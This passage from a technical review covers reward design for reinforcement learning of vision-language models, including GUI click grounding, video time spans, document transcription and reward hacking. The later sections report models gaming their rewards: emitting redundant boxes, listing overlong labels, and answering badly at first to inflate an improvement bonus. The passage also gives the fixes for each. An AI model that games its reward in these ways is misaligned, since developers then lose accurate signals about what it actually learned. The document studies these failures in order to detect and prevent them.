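Yuan and colleagues tested SE-GUI on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software on high-resolution screens. With filtered training data, accuracy was 35.8% for a pass/fail reward and 40.0% for the distance-based one. The distance-based reward raised accuracy on computer-aided design software from 14.8% to 36.4%, but lowered it by 3.5 points on creative software and 2.4 points on scientific software. Filtering the data raised overall accuracy by 8.7 points under either reward, more than changing the reward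 did.

Tang and colleagues found a larger difference on ScreenSpot-v2, which covers phones, desktops and websites.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail, click inside the button | 87.4 |
| Pass/fail, IoU above 0.5 | 85.8 |
| Gaussian, but 0 outside the button | 88.4 |
| Gaussian with the same spread for every button | 87.8 |
| Full GUI-G² | 93.3 |

Grading only the hits raised the score one point above pass/fail training, so most of the improvement came from giving credit to misses. The reward's spread also had to match the size of the button. But Tang and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.8, above every trained version except the full one. As in OPERA, sparse rewards alone don't explain a drop below the untrained model, so the pass/fail runs may have had another problem.

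In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) start from a stronger model, which they had already fine-tuned on millions of examples, and the advantage of graded rewards nearly disappears. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 70.5 with a pass/fail reward, 69.6 with a distance-based one and 70.8 with a Gaussian one. Data selection may explain part of this, because the team keeps only examples on which the model succeeds in one, two or three of four attempts, so most groups contain both hits and misses. SE-GUI's difficulty filter removes examples that the model always gets right but keeps those it always gets wrong, where a graded reward can help most. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), which uses a pass/fail reward, also filters its data, keeping tasks with pass rates between 0% and 75%.

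Differences of a point or less also mean little without repeated runs. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 varied by up to 2.6 points between runs of the same recipe.

### What GuirlVG compared

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed both the output and the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL for 500 steps with groups of six answers, then measured how often its clicks landed inside the target on the original ScreenSpot benchmark. When the model output a box, the centre of the box counted as the click.

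| Output | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Pass/fail, IoU above 0.5 | 79.9 |
| Box | Raw IoU | 81.6 |
| Point | Pass/fail, within 80 pixels of the centre | 82.7 |
| Point | Pass/fail, inside the target | 83.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning with the same training settings scored 82.6, so reinforcement learning with a poorly chosen output and reward would have looked worse than the simpler method. Kang and colleagues conclude that the reward should match what the task requires, which here is a point inside the target.

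For boxes, a raw IoU reward scored 1.7 points higher than a reward with an IoU threshold of 0.5. This directly compares a graded reward with a pass/fail one, but Kang and colleagues did not tune the threshold, and the test measured clicks rather than how tightly the boxes fit. Both point rewards are pass/fail, so comparing them does not test distance-based or Gaussian rewards.

The fixed radius of 80 pixels scored only 0.7 points below the exact test, even though it gives full reward to clicks that miss a small icon by a wide margin and none to many good clicks on a wide banner. Other settings mattered at least as much as the reward. In later runs with the best reward, increasing the group size from six to eight lowered accuracy from 87.4 to 83.9, a drop as large as the gap between the best and worst rows of the table.

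### When a near miss is the wrong button

A developer could apply the loose-to-strict idea to clicks by first accepting an enlarged area around each button, then shrinking it to the button's true size. The last stage would then reward exactly the clicks that land on the button, whereas an IoU schedule has to end at a threshold that someone picks. None of the click recipes above uses a shrinking area.

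The idea works best for isolated targets. With two equal buttons side by side, it encourages the same hedging as a loose IoU threshold. If the accepted area is twice as wide as the button, a click anywhere between the two centres passes whichever button is the target. GUI-G², which uses no schedule, has a similar problem. Suppose the gap between the buttons is a fifth of their width and the predicted box has the right size. Clicking in the middle of the gap then earns an average reward of 1.32, compared with 1.27 for clicking on either button, even though a click in the gap does nothing and a click on a button would be right half of the time.

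A click far from the annotated button can also be correct, because web pages often have several links to the same place. When Yuan, Yao and colleagues executed models' clicks on two web applications, the clicks outside the annotated box had the intended effect about one time in five on one application and one in three on the other. A distance-based reward gives such clicks little credit. But rewarding them in training made no reliable difference in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, where the average change was less than a quarter of a point on each of four test sets.

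### Time spans in video

A model that searches a video for an event, such as a person opening a door, outputs a start and an end time. The IoU of two time spans is the length of their overlap divided by the total length they cover together. If the event runs from 20 to 30 seconds and the model answers 22 to 34, the overlap is 8 seconds and the total is 14, so the IoU is 0.57.

A given threshold is more lenient for spans than for boxes, because a span can be wrong in only one dimension. Shifting a span by 10% of its length gives an IoU of 0.82, while shifting a box by 10% of both its width and its height gives 0.68.

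Most recipes use a graded reward. *VideoChat-R1* (2025) adds the raw IoU to a format term, and *TimeLens* (2025) drops the written reasoning and uses the IoU alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, multiply the IoU by a penalty for errors at each end:

r = IoU · (1 − start error / video length) · (1 − end error / video length)

They introduce the penalty because IoU can be high even for an inaccurate answer when the event fills most of the video. If the event lasts the whole 30 seconds of a clip and the model answers 10 to 25 seconds, the IoU is 0.50 but the reward is 0.28. The penalty is much smaller in long videos. For the earlier answer of 22 to 34 seconds, it lowers the reward by 5% in a two-minute video and by 0.2% in an hour-long one.

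Both rewards are zero for every span that misses the event. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLens2*, therefore add a distance term to the IoU:

exp(−W / length of the event)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted span's time must move to match the correct span. For spans of equal length, it is the shift between them. The table uses the same event, which runs from 20 to 30 seconds in a two-minute video.

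| Predicted span | IoU | Time-R1 | *TimeLens2*, distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 34 seconds | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 32 to 42 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 80 to 90 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The distance term gave GRPO a usable ranking in 75.8% of the groups where every answer had an IoU of zero. It also helps when an event happens more than once. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an answer that finds only one of two moments has an IoU of 0.50 and an answer that finds part of both has 0.43, but the distance term ranks the second answer higher.

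*Beyond Scalar IoU* (Cho, Jhoo and Kim, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, where answers with the same IoU get the same reward. The method gives extra weight to the parts of the event that few other answers in the group cover. If most answers find the first half of an event and one finds the second half, that one earns more. In otherwise identical runs, this beat raw IoU on average across two benchmarks, even when the strength of the reweighting was fixed.

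### Cutoffs and schedules for time spans

Two recent recipes add a fixed cutoff to a graded reward. *VideoTemp-o3* (2026) subtracts a penalty λ from the IoU when the IoU is below a threshold, to discourage arbitrary guesses. When every answer in a group contains a span, the penalty works like the bonus for passing in EGM's reward for boxes, so it has no effect if all the guesses are below the threshold.

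*Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning about time, because only 8.3% of the reasoning that Time-R1 wrote on one test set mentioned an explicit time. In Cho and colleagues' formula, an answer gets this extra reward only if its IoU exceeds a threshold, which prevents convincing reasoning from earning a bonus when the predicted span is badly wrong.

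None of these methods raises the cutoff during training, but several change which examples the model trains on or how often it sees them. After each pass through the data, Wang and colleagues remove examples whose IoU exceeds 0.7. Zhu and colleagues sample examples more often if the model scored poorly on them before reinforcement learning.

*Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering* (2026) comes closest to a loose-to-strict schedule. It trains on long events first and short ones later, so the permitted error in seconds shrinks during training although the reward rule stays the same. For example, shifting a correct span by three seconds leaves an IoU of 0.90 for a one-minute event but only 0.25 for a five-second one. The paper rewards the share of the predicted span that lies inside the event, not the IoU, so a one-second answer inside a ten-second event earns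 full reward. The model can therefore still pass the test for a short event by answering with an even shorter span.

The argument for starting with a loose threshold and tightening it also applies well to single events, because moving one end of the predicted span closer to the correct time improves the prediction. However, raw IoU combined with a distance term already rewards this improvement at every stage, so a moving threshold adds less.

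### Documents and tables

A model that transcribes a scanned page outputs text, and the usual score is based on edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct text. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

If the page says "Total: 1,250.00" and the model writes "Total: 1,280.00", one of 15 characters is wrong and the similarity is 0.93.

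For whole pages, a graded reward is much more practical than an exact match. A model that gets each character right 99.9% of the time, independently, transcribes a 3,000-character page perfectly only 5% of the time. With an exact-match reward, all eight answers would fail in about two thirds of eight-answer groups, leaving those groups without a signal. With a threshold of 0.95 on edit similarity, nearly every answer would pass, which also leaves little signal. Using edit similarity itself as the reward separates these answers and gives credit for each corrected character.

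Tables also have a structure, which developers can score by treating the table as a tree. The table is the root, its rows are the branches and its cells are the leaves. Tree similarity is then

similarity = 1 − tree edit distance / number of nodes in the larger tree

where inserting or deleting a node costs 1, and changing the text of a cell costs between 0 and 1, depending on how much of it changes. A table with three rows and two columns has 10 nodes. If the model leaves out a row, three nodes are missing and the similarity is 0.70. If it instead writes 1,280.00 for 1,250.00 in one cell, the similarity is 0.99. A strict check is still necessary before this calculation, because a program can't build a tree from table code that it can't read.

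The loose-to-strict argument fails for fields that must match exactly, such as the amount due on an invoice. Suppose the subtotal is 1,250.00 and the correct total is 1,350.00. A model that copies the subtotal gets seven of eight characters right, for a similarity of 0.88. A model that finds the total but misreads it as 7,850.00 gets 0.75. The first answer scores higher, but it comes from the wrong line, and reading that line more accurately will never produce the total.

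A threshold schedule could make this worse. At a threshold of 0.8, training reinforces the subtotal and discourages the misread total. If the model ends up writing the subtotal every time, raising the threshold to 1 gives all the answers in each group the same reward, so training can't correct the mistake.

The type of action a computer-using model chooses is also either right or wrong, since scrolling is not partly correct when the model should click. Shi and colleagues give a reward of 0.1 for the right type of action and, only if that is right, another 0.9 for a click inside the target.

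A developer can check each field of an invoice for an exact match and set the reward to the share of fields that match. With ten fields, the reward has eleven levels, so the model can improve gradually, but a nearly correct amount still gets no credit.

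## How models earn high rewards for bad boxes

A box reward only approximates what the developer wants, so training can raise the reward while making the boxes less useful. Ni and colleagues attributed OPERA's poor result at a threshold of 0.3 to this problem, which suggests that a stricter threshold would prevent it. Whether a stricter threshold works depends on what the model exploits, which might be loose box edges, the number of boxes or a flaw in the scoring program.

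### Two definitions of reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π, R) be the average reward that a model with behaviour π earns under reward R. A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if there are two behaviours π and π′ with

J(π, R_proxy) < J(π′, R_proxy) and J(π, R_true) > J(π′, R_true)

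In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Here the true reward is the IoU, and the proxy is a pass/fail reward that passes boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. On a single question with one fixed box per model, a box with a higher IoU never earns a lower pass/fail reward. With two questions, a model can earn a higher average pass/fail reward despite having a lower mean IoU. Suppose one model's boxes have IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5, and another's have 1.0 and 0.4. The first model earns an average pass/fail reward of 1 and the second earns 0.5, but the second has the higher mean IoU (0.7 against 0.5).

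Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may behave in any randomised way, a pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all behaviours identically or one of them is constant. Almost every practical reward is therefore hackable in this sense, including raw IoU if the user wants anything besides IoU. Hackability in this sense means only that hacking is possible, so it is little help in predicting what training will do.

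Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the trained model with a base policy, which in fine-tuning is naturally the model before reinforcement learning. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking then means that training on the proxy leaves the model worse than it was:

J(π_trained, R_true) < J(π_base, R_true)

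*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies this inequality to any model optimised for the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to the best possible model under the proxy, and notes that the definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. The first version suits fine-tuning better, because a run of a few thousand steps rarely reaches the optimum.

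To apply either definition, the developer has to specify the true reward, which depends on how the box will be used. A box that is far too small is a failure if a program will crop the picture to it, but harmless if the program will only click on its centre.

### Hacking, indifference and failure to learn

A model can also produce bad boxes without any hacking. One cause is indifference, or reward ambiguity, in which boxes of different quality earn the same reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it removes distinctions in this way but never reverses them. For one question and one fixed box, a pass/fail reward is a simplification of the IoU.

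Another cause is that the model fails to learn, usually because rewards are sparse. *Think Before You Locate* reports that on 20 of 128 hard training questions, all eight sampled boxes had an IoU below 0.5. If no box passes on any question, a pass/fail reward is constant, so it correlates with nothing and doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy.

A loose threshold mainly makes the model indifferent between boxes that pass it, but it leads to reward hacking when the model is uncertain and can hedge. In the earlier example of an object in one of two adjacent places, a model that is 60% sure of one place can draw a box around both. At a threshold of 0.5, this raises its average reward from 0.6 to 1 but lowers its mean IoU from 0.6 to 0.5.

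Comparing the model before and after training on held-out questions would separate the three cases.

| | Acc@τ at the training threshold | Mean IoU | Most common groups late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn | Unchanged | Unchanged | Every box fails |
| Indifference | Higher | Higher, then flat or drifting | Every box passes |
| Hacking by hedging | Higher | Lower | Every box passes |

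Comparing the sizes of the predicted and annotated boxes gives further evidence, because hedging specifically makes boxes too large, while indifference allows errors in any direction. The same measurements would test Ni and colleagues' explanation of the OPERA run.

### Redundant boxes in VLM-R1

Surplus boxes were a known problem before GRPO. In *Tuning Computer Vision Models with Task Rewards* (2023), Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a detector on annotations and then tuned it with an older reinforcement-learning method, which raised its mAP on COCO from about 39 to about 54. Their reward for finding more objects included a penalty for duplicate boxes.

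In VLM-R1, Shen and colleagues first tried detection rewards without such a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find objects from a list of descriptions and used the mAP of each answer as the reward. The answers became much longer during training, especially without a KL term. In sample images, the model drew large numbers of boxes, many with identical coordinates, and still earned a fairly high reward.

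Shen and colleagues trace this to how COCO's scoring program treats absent categories. The prompt lists the objects in the picture and one to three descriptions that match nothing in it. The program ignores any category with no annotated object in the images being scored. During training it scores one picture at a time, so a box for an absent category doesn't lower the reward. In the final test it scores the whole dataset, where every category appears in at least one picture, so the same box counts as a false positive.

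Average precision also does not penalize surplus boxes in categories that are present, provided they rank below the last correct box. These boxes lower precision without changing recall, so they do not reduce the area under the precision-recall curve. If all boxes have the same confidence and are ranked in the order the model wrote them, the model can list its best boxes first and then keep guessing without lowering its score.

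Shen and colleagues fixed the problem by multiplying the mAP by a penalty for surplus boxes. With L_gt annotated objects and L_pred predicted ones, the new reward, called odLength, is

R = min(1, L_gt / L_pred) × mAP

Suppose the prompt asks for dogs and bicycles, but the picture contains three dogs and no bicycles. In the table, each correct box fits almost perfectly.

| Answer | mAP | odLength |
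|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two dogs, then one false bicycle | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two dogs, then four false bicycles | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two dogs, six false dogs, then the third dog | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| All three dogs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With plain mAP, the model can raise its reward by guessing boxes until one matches the third dog. With odLength, those guesses lower the reward by more than the third dog adds. odLength still doesn't penalize one false bicycle, because the penalty starts only when the model predicts more boxes than there are objects.

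The next table gives the test results. Precision and recall are measured at an IoU of 0.5 on a subset of COCO. OVDEval is a detection benchmark whose score corrects for inflated average precision.

| Training reward | COCO mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Average precision at 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
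| odLength | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

This is hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, since training on mAP lowered the test mAP from 14.2 to 11.8. Recall also fell slightly, so the model didn't find more objects by adding boxes. With the penalty, the same model gained 6.9 points over its starting score. It also began using its written reasoning to identify which of the listed objects were present before giving any boxes.

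### Long label lists in AffectGPT-R1

The same problem occurs when the output is a list of words. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, without limiting it to a fixed set of words. The reward compares the model's list with human labels and treats synonyms as one emotion. A redundant synonym therefore doesn't lower the reward, and each additional word may match another label. During training, the lists became long and repetitive.

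Lian and colleagues tried three factors that lower the reward when the model predicts n labels but the annotation has only m. For each factor, the table shows how it changes the rewards for two answers and the test score of the model trained with it.

| Factor | m = 3, n = 6 | m = 1, n = 2 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67.44 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67.79 |
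| log m / log n | 0.61 | 0 | 68.05 |

The factor m/n has the same form as the penalty in odLength. All three factors stopped the overlong lists, but Lian and colleagues advise against 1/(n − m + 1) because the reward deteriorated during training. They describe the logarithmic factor as the most lenient, which is true for most long lists. When the annotation has a single label, however, log m is zero, so one extra word removes the whole reward.

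Unlike in VLM-R1, the problem doesn't show up in the test score. The model with no penalty scored highest, because the test uses the same kind of comparison as the reward. This counts as hacking only if the goal includes a short, readable list as well as a high test score. The evidence for hacking is the length of the lists.

### Poor first answers in part grounding

The part-finding model in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* gives a first answer, criticises it, then gives a final one. To encourage useful corrections, the reward includes a term for the improvement from the first answer to the last. In a test run with a simple version of this term, the IoU of the first answer rose for a while, then collapsed towards zero. The paper attributes this to the model learning to answer badly at first so that it could improve by more. The team could see the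 collapse because they plotted the first answer's IoU separately.

Their fix compares the final answer with an outside baseline as well. Before training, they ran SAM3, a separate model that outlines objects from short phrases, on every training question and stored its IoU. If a is the IoU of the first answer, b that of the final answer and s that of SAM3, the improvement term is

2 × max(0, b − max(a, s))

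The first and final answers also earn 2a and 2b. The table adds these three terms for a final answer with an IoU of 0.8.

| IoU of the first answer | Total without a baseline | Total with a SAM3 IoU of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Without the baseline, every first answer leads to the same total, because any reward the first answer loses is regained as reward for improvement. The collapse may therefore have been drift. If the test run also left out the first answer's own reward, a poor first answer would earn more (3.0 for an IoU of 0.1 and 1.8 for 0.7), and the collapse would be reward hacking. The paper's description of the run is consistent with both explanations. In either case, the baseline gives the model an incentive to make its first answer at least as good as SAM3's.

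With the full reward, the first answers stayed good, and the model gradually stopped changing them. The final model scored 75.40 on the InstructPart benchmark with only one answer and 75.56 with the whole procedure.

### Hit rewards, IoU rewards and box size

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *GUI-G1* that two common rewards for locating buttons on a screen push box size in opposite directions. One is a hit reward, which is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the button, and the other is the raw IoU. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 300 examples each from phones, websites and desktop programs, and tracked hits, IoU and relative box size during training.

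| Reward | Hits | IoU | Box size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Rose | Fell later in training | Shrank |
| Raw IoU | Fell | Rose | Grew |

Suppose the button is 100 × 40 pixels. A 20 × 10 pixel box in its middle scores a hit but has an IoU of only 0.05. A box 220 pixels wide and 40 high that starts at the button's left edge has an IoU of 0.45, but its centre is 10 pixels to the right of the button, so it misses. The hit reward is therefore higher for the small box, even though its IoU is much lower.

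Zhou and colleagues call both trends reward hacking. For a program that only clicks, the shrinking boxes are better described as indifference to size, because the hit reward doesn't depend on box size and the clicks improved. The IoU result is more serious because the reward rose while the model hit fewer buttons.

The two rewards can disagree in this way only about boxes with an IoU of 0.5 or less. If the IoU is above 0.5, the shared area is more than half of the predicted box, so the button covers more than half of both the box's width and its height. This means the button covers the box's centre, so the click is a hit.

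Their remedy combines both rewards with a term for coordinate accuracy:

R = R_hit + 0.25 · IoU + 0.125 · R_box

R_box is the harmonic mean of four numbers, one for each coordinate, each equal to 1 minus the error as a share of the image's width or height. Zhou and colleagues report that adding R_box improved both hits and IoU and brought the boxes closer to the right size. This is surprising given the weights above, because on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, making the box for the 100-pixel button twice as wide lowers the R_box part of the reward by 0.002 and the IoU part by 0.125. The balance between hits and IoU probably matters more than R_box. When Zhou and colleagues used R_box alone, the model stopped producing readable answers, which they attribute to R_box rewarding badly placed boxes.

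Another remedy is to have the model predict a point instead of a box, because a point has no size to distort. In GuirlVG, a hit reward on points gave the best accuracy.

### The right box for the wrong reason

A box can match the annotation even if the model has misunderstood the question. If a training picture contains only one dog, the model can ignore the words "on the left" and still earn full reward. In medical images, a model might learn where a lesion usually appears without learning to recognise one.

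*Think Before You Locate* suggests this as a possible explanation for one of its results. The team first taught a 4-billion-parameter model to reason about sequences of medical images, then trained it with GRPO, using IoU plus a format term as the reward. Mean IoU over eight tasks rose by 0.37 points. Six tasks improved, led by object tracking with a gain of 3.13 points. IoU fell by 0.78 points on finding a matching patch and by 4.55 points on concept grounding, in which the model must recognise the same lesion or structure in very different images. Acc@0.5 on concept grounding fell by 6.70 points.

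The authors suggest that rewarding overlap can make a model worse at recognizing medical findings, because its box can overlap the target even when it hasn't identified the finding. They stress that they did not isolate the cause. Each result comes from a single training run, and a 9-billion-parameter model showed no such drop (its concept score rose by 0.17 points, well within the margin of error).

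Training rewarded IoU, so the drop in IoU means that the model's answers to these questions would have earned less reward. If the model had learned to place overlapping boxes without recognising the lesion, its IoU should have stayed high. The model may have traded concept grounding for gains on other tasks, or learned shortcuts that worked on the training images but not on the test images. The training reward for concept questions alone would help distinguish these explanations, since a shortcut would raise it and a trade-off would lower it. Repeated runs would show whether the drop is real.

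The team also tested whether the model's boxes depend on its written reasoning. Before GRPO, they replaced each answer's reasoning with text from a different task, and mean IoU fell by 12.2 points. The drop was 5.5 points on concept grounding and 18.0 on object tracking. The boxes depend on the text, but the test doesn't show that the text describes how the model found them.

### What a stricter threshold can fix

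None of these teams tested a rising threshold as a cure. The mechanisms still show where it could help.

A stricter threshold reduces slack in the edges of a single box. It limits how far a box can be too large or too small, and above 0.5 it also rules out boxes whose centres miss the target. Hedging becomes harder too. Suppose the model can't decide between a narrow box of width a and a wide one of width b, which share their other three edges. A box of width w passes in both cases if a/w ≥ τ and w/b ≥ τ. Such a width exists whenever

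a / b ≥ τ²

At a threshold of 0.5, the model can hedge between two boxes if the narrower is at least 25% as wide as the other. That minimum rises to 64% at a threshold of 0.8 and 81% at 0.9. Raising the threshold therefore first rules out hedging between boxes whose widths differ most, but the model can still hedge between boxes of similar width at any threshold below 1.

The number of boxes is a separate problem. VLM-R1 tested this incidentally by training one model with average precision at 0.5, a single loose threshold, and another with mAP, which averages precision over ten thresholds up to 0.95. Training with mAP raised the test mAP from 11.4 to 11.8, but both models still produced far too many false boxes. Adding the penalty raised the test mAP to 21.1. In Vision-R1, where the reward already penalised poor boxes, stricter cutoffs reduced their number but also lowered recall.

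Raising the threshold can't correct the choice of object either. A box around the wrong dog usually fails even a loose threshold, while a model that happens to find the right dog through a shortcut can pass at 0.95. Some rewards don't check which object the model chose. The part-grounding recipe gives credit if the predicted part lies inside any suitable object, so a box around a wheel on the wrong car earns credit. According to the paper, this should do little harm because few of the training images contain several objects of the same kind.

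If the annotation is wrong, a stricter threshold can reject accurate boxes and reward less accurate ones. Suppose an object measures 100 × 100 pixels and the annotator always leaves a margin of 5 pixels on each side. A tight box has an IoU of 0.83 with the annotation, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.9, where the model has to include some of the margin to earn any reward. If the annotation marks the wrong object, a correct box fails at every threshold.

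Random errors in the reward do less damage than consistent ones. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, about a fifth of the training questions had another element on the page with the same effect as the annotated one, and the reward marked clicks on it as wrong. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these errors act as noise that averages out, which would explain why correcting the reward made almost no difference.

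A format bonus has more influence when the threshold is higher, because more groups then contain only failing boxes, and in those groups format alone determines the advantages. Giving the bonus only to answers whose box passes would prevent this, but a model that often writes unreadable answers would then get less help learning the format.

### Penalties, held-out measures and inspection

A penalty works best when it targets the quantity that the model exploits, as odLength does with the number of boxes. But the reward then depends on that quantity being annotated correctly. Suppose a picture contains four dogs and the annotator marked only three. If the model finds all four and lists the unmarked one last, plain mAP still scores the answer 1, while odLength scores it 0.75. Shen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing a training dataset with complete annotations. On a dataset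 with many unmarked objects, the same penalty would teach the model to leave objects out.

A KL term is a more general safeguard. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing movement away from the base policy can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty needs to be stronger when the proxy is more weakly correlated with the true reward. They recommend measuring that movement with the χ² divergence, which worked better than KL in their experiments. Such penalties make gains slower or smaller, and Lian and colleagues removed the KL term from AffectGPT-R1 because it held back performance.

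Held-out scores reveal hacking only if they don't share the flaw in the reward. Shen and colleagues noticed the problem in VLM-R1 because their test counted boxes for absent categories. In AffectGPT-R1 the test shared the flaw, so the score rose with the hack. Developers can cover more cases by also recording simple properties of the output:

- the number of predicted boxes for each annotated object
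- the area of matched boxes relative to the annotation
- the share of objects with no matching box
- the IoU of each intermediate answer, if the model gives several

None of these needs a new dataset, and each would have shown at least one of the failures above. A change in one of them doesn't prove hacking. For example, boxes may grow because they were too small at the start.

People still need to look at the outputs. The answers with the highest rewards are the most useful to check, because hacking produces bad answers that score well, while a random sample mostly shows ordinary mistakes. For medical images, the reviewer must also know enough to tell whether the box marks the right structure.

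A drop in test scores can also come from the test setup. The medical team's early GRPO runs seemed to lose 3 to 5 points, but the team saw a similar drop after saving and reloading the model without any training. The export had stored a lower limit on image resolution, and restoring the original setting reproduced the earlier predictions exactly.
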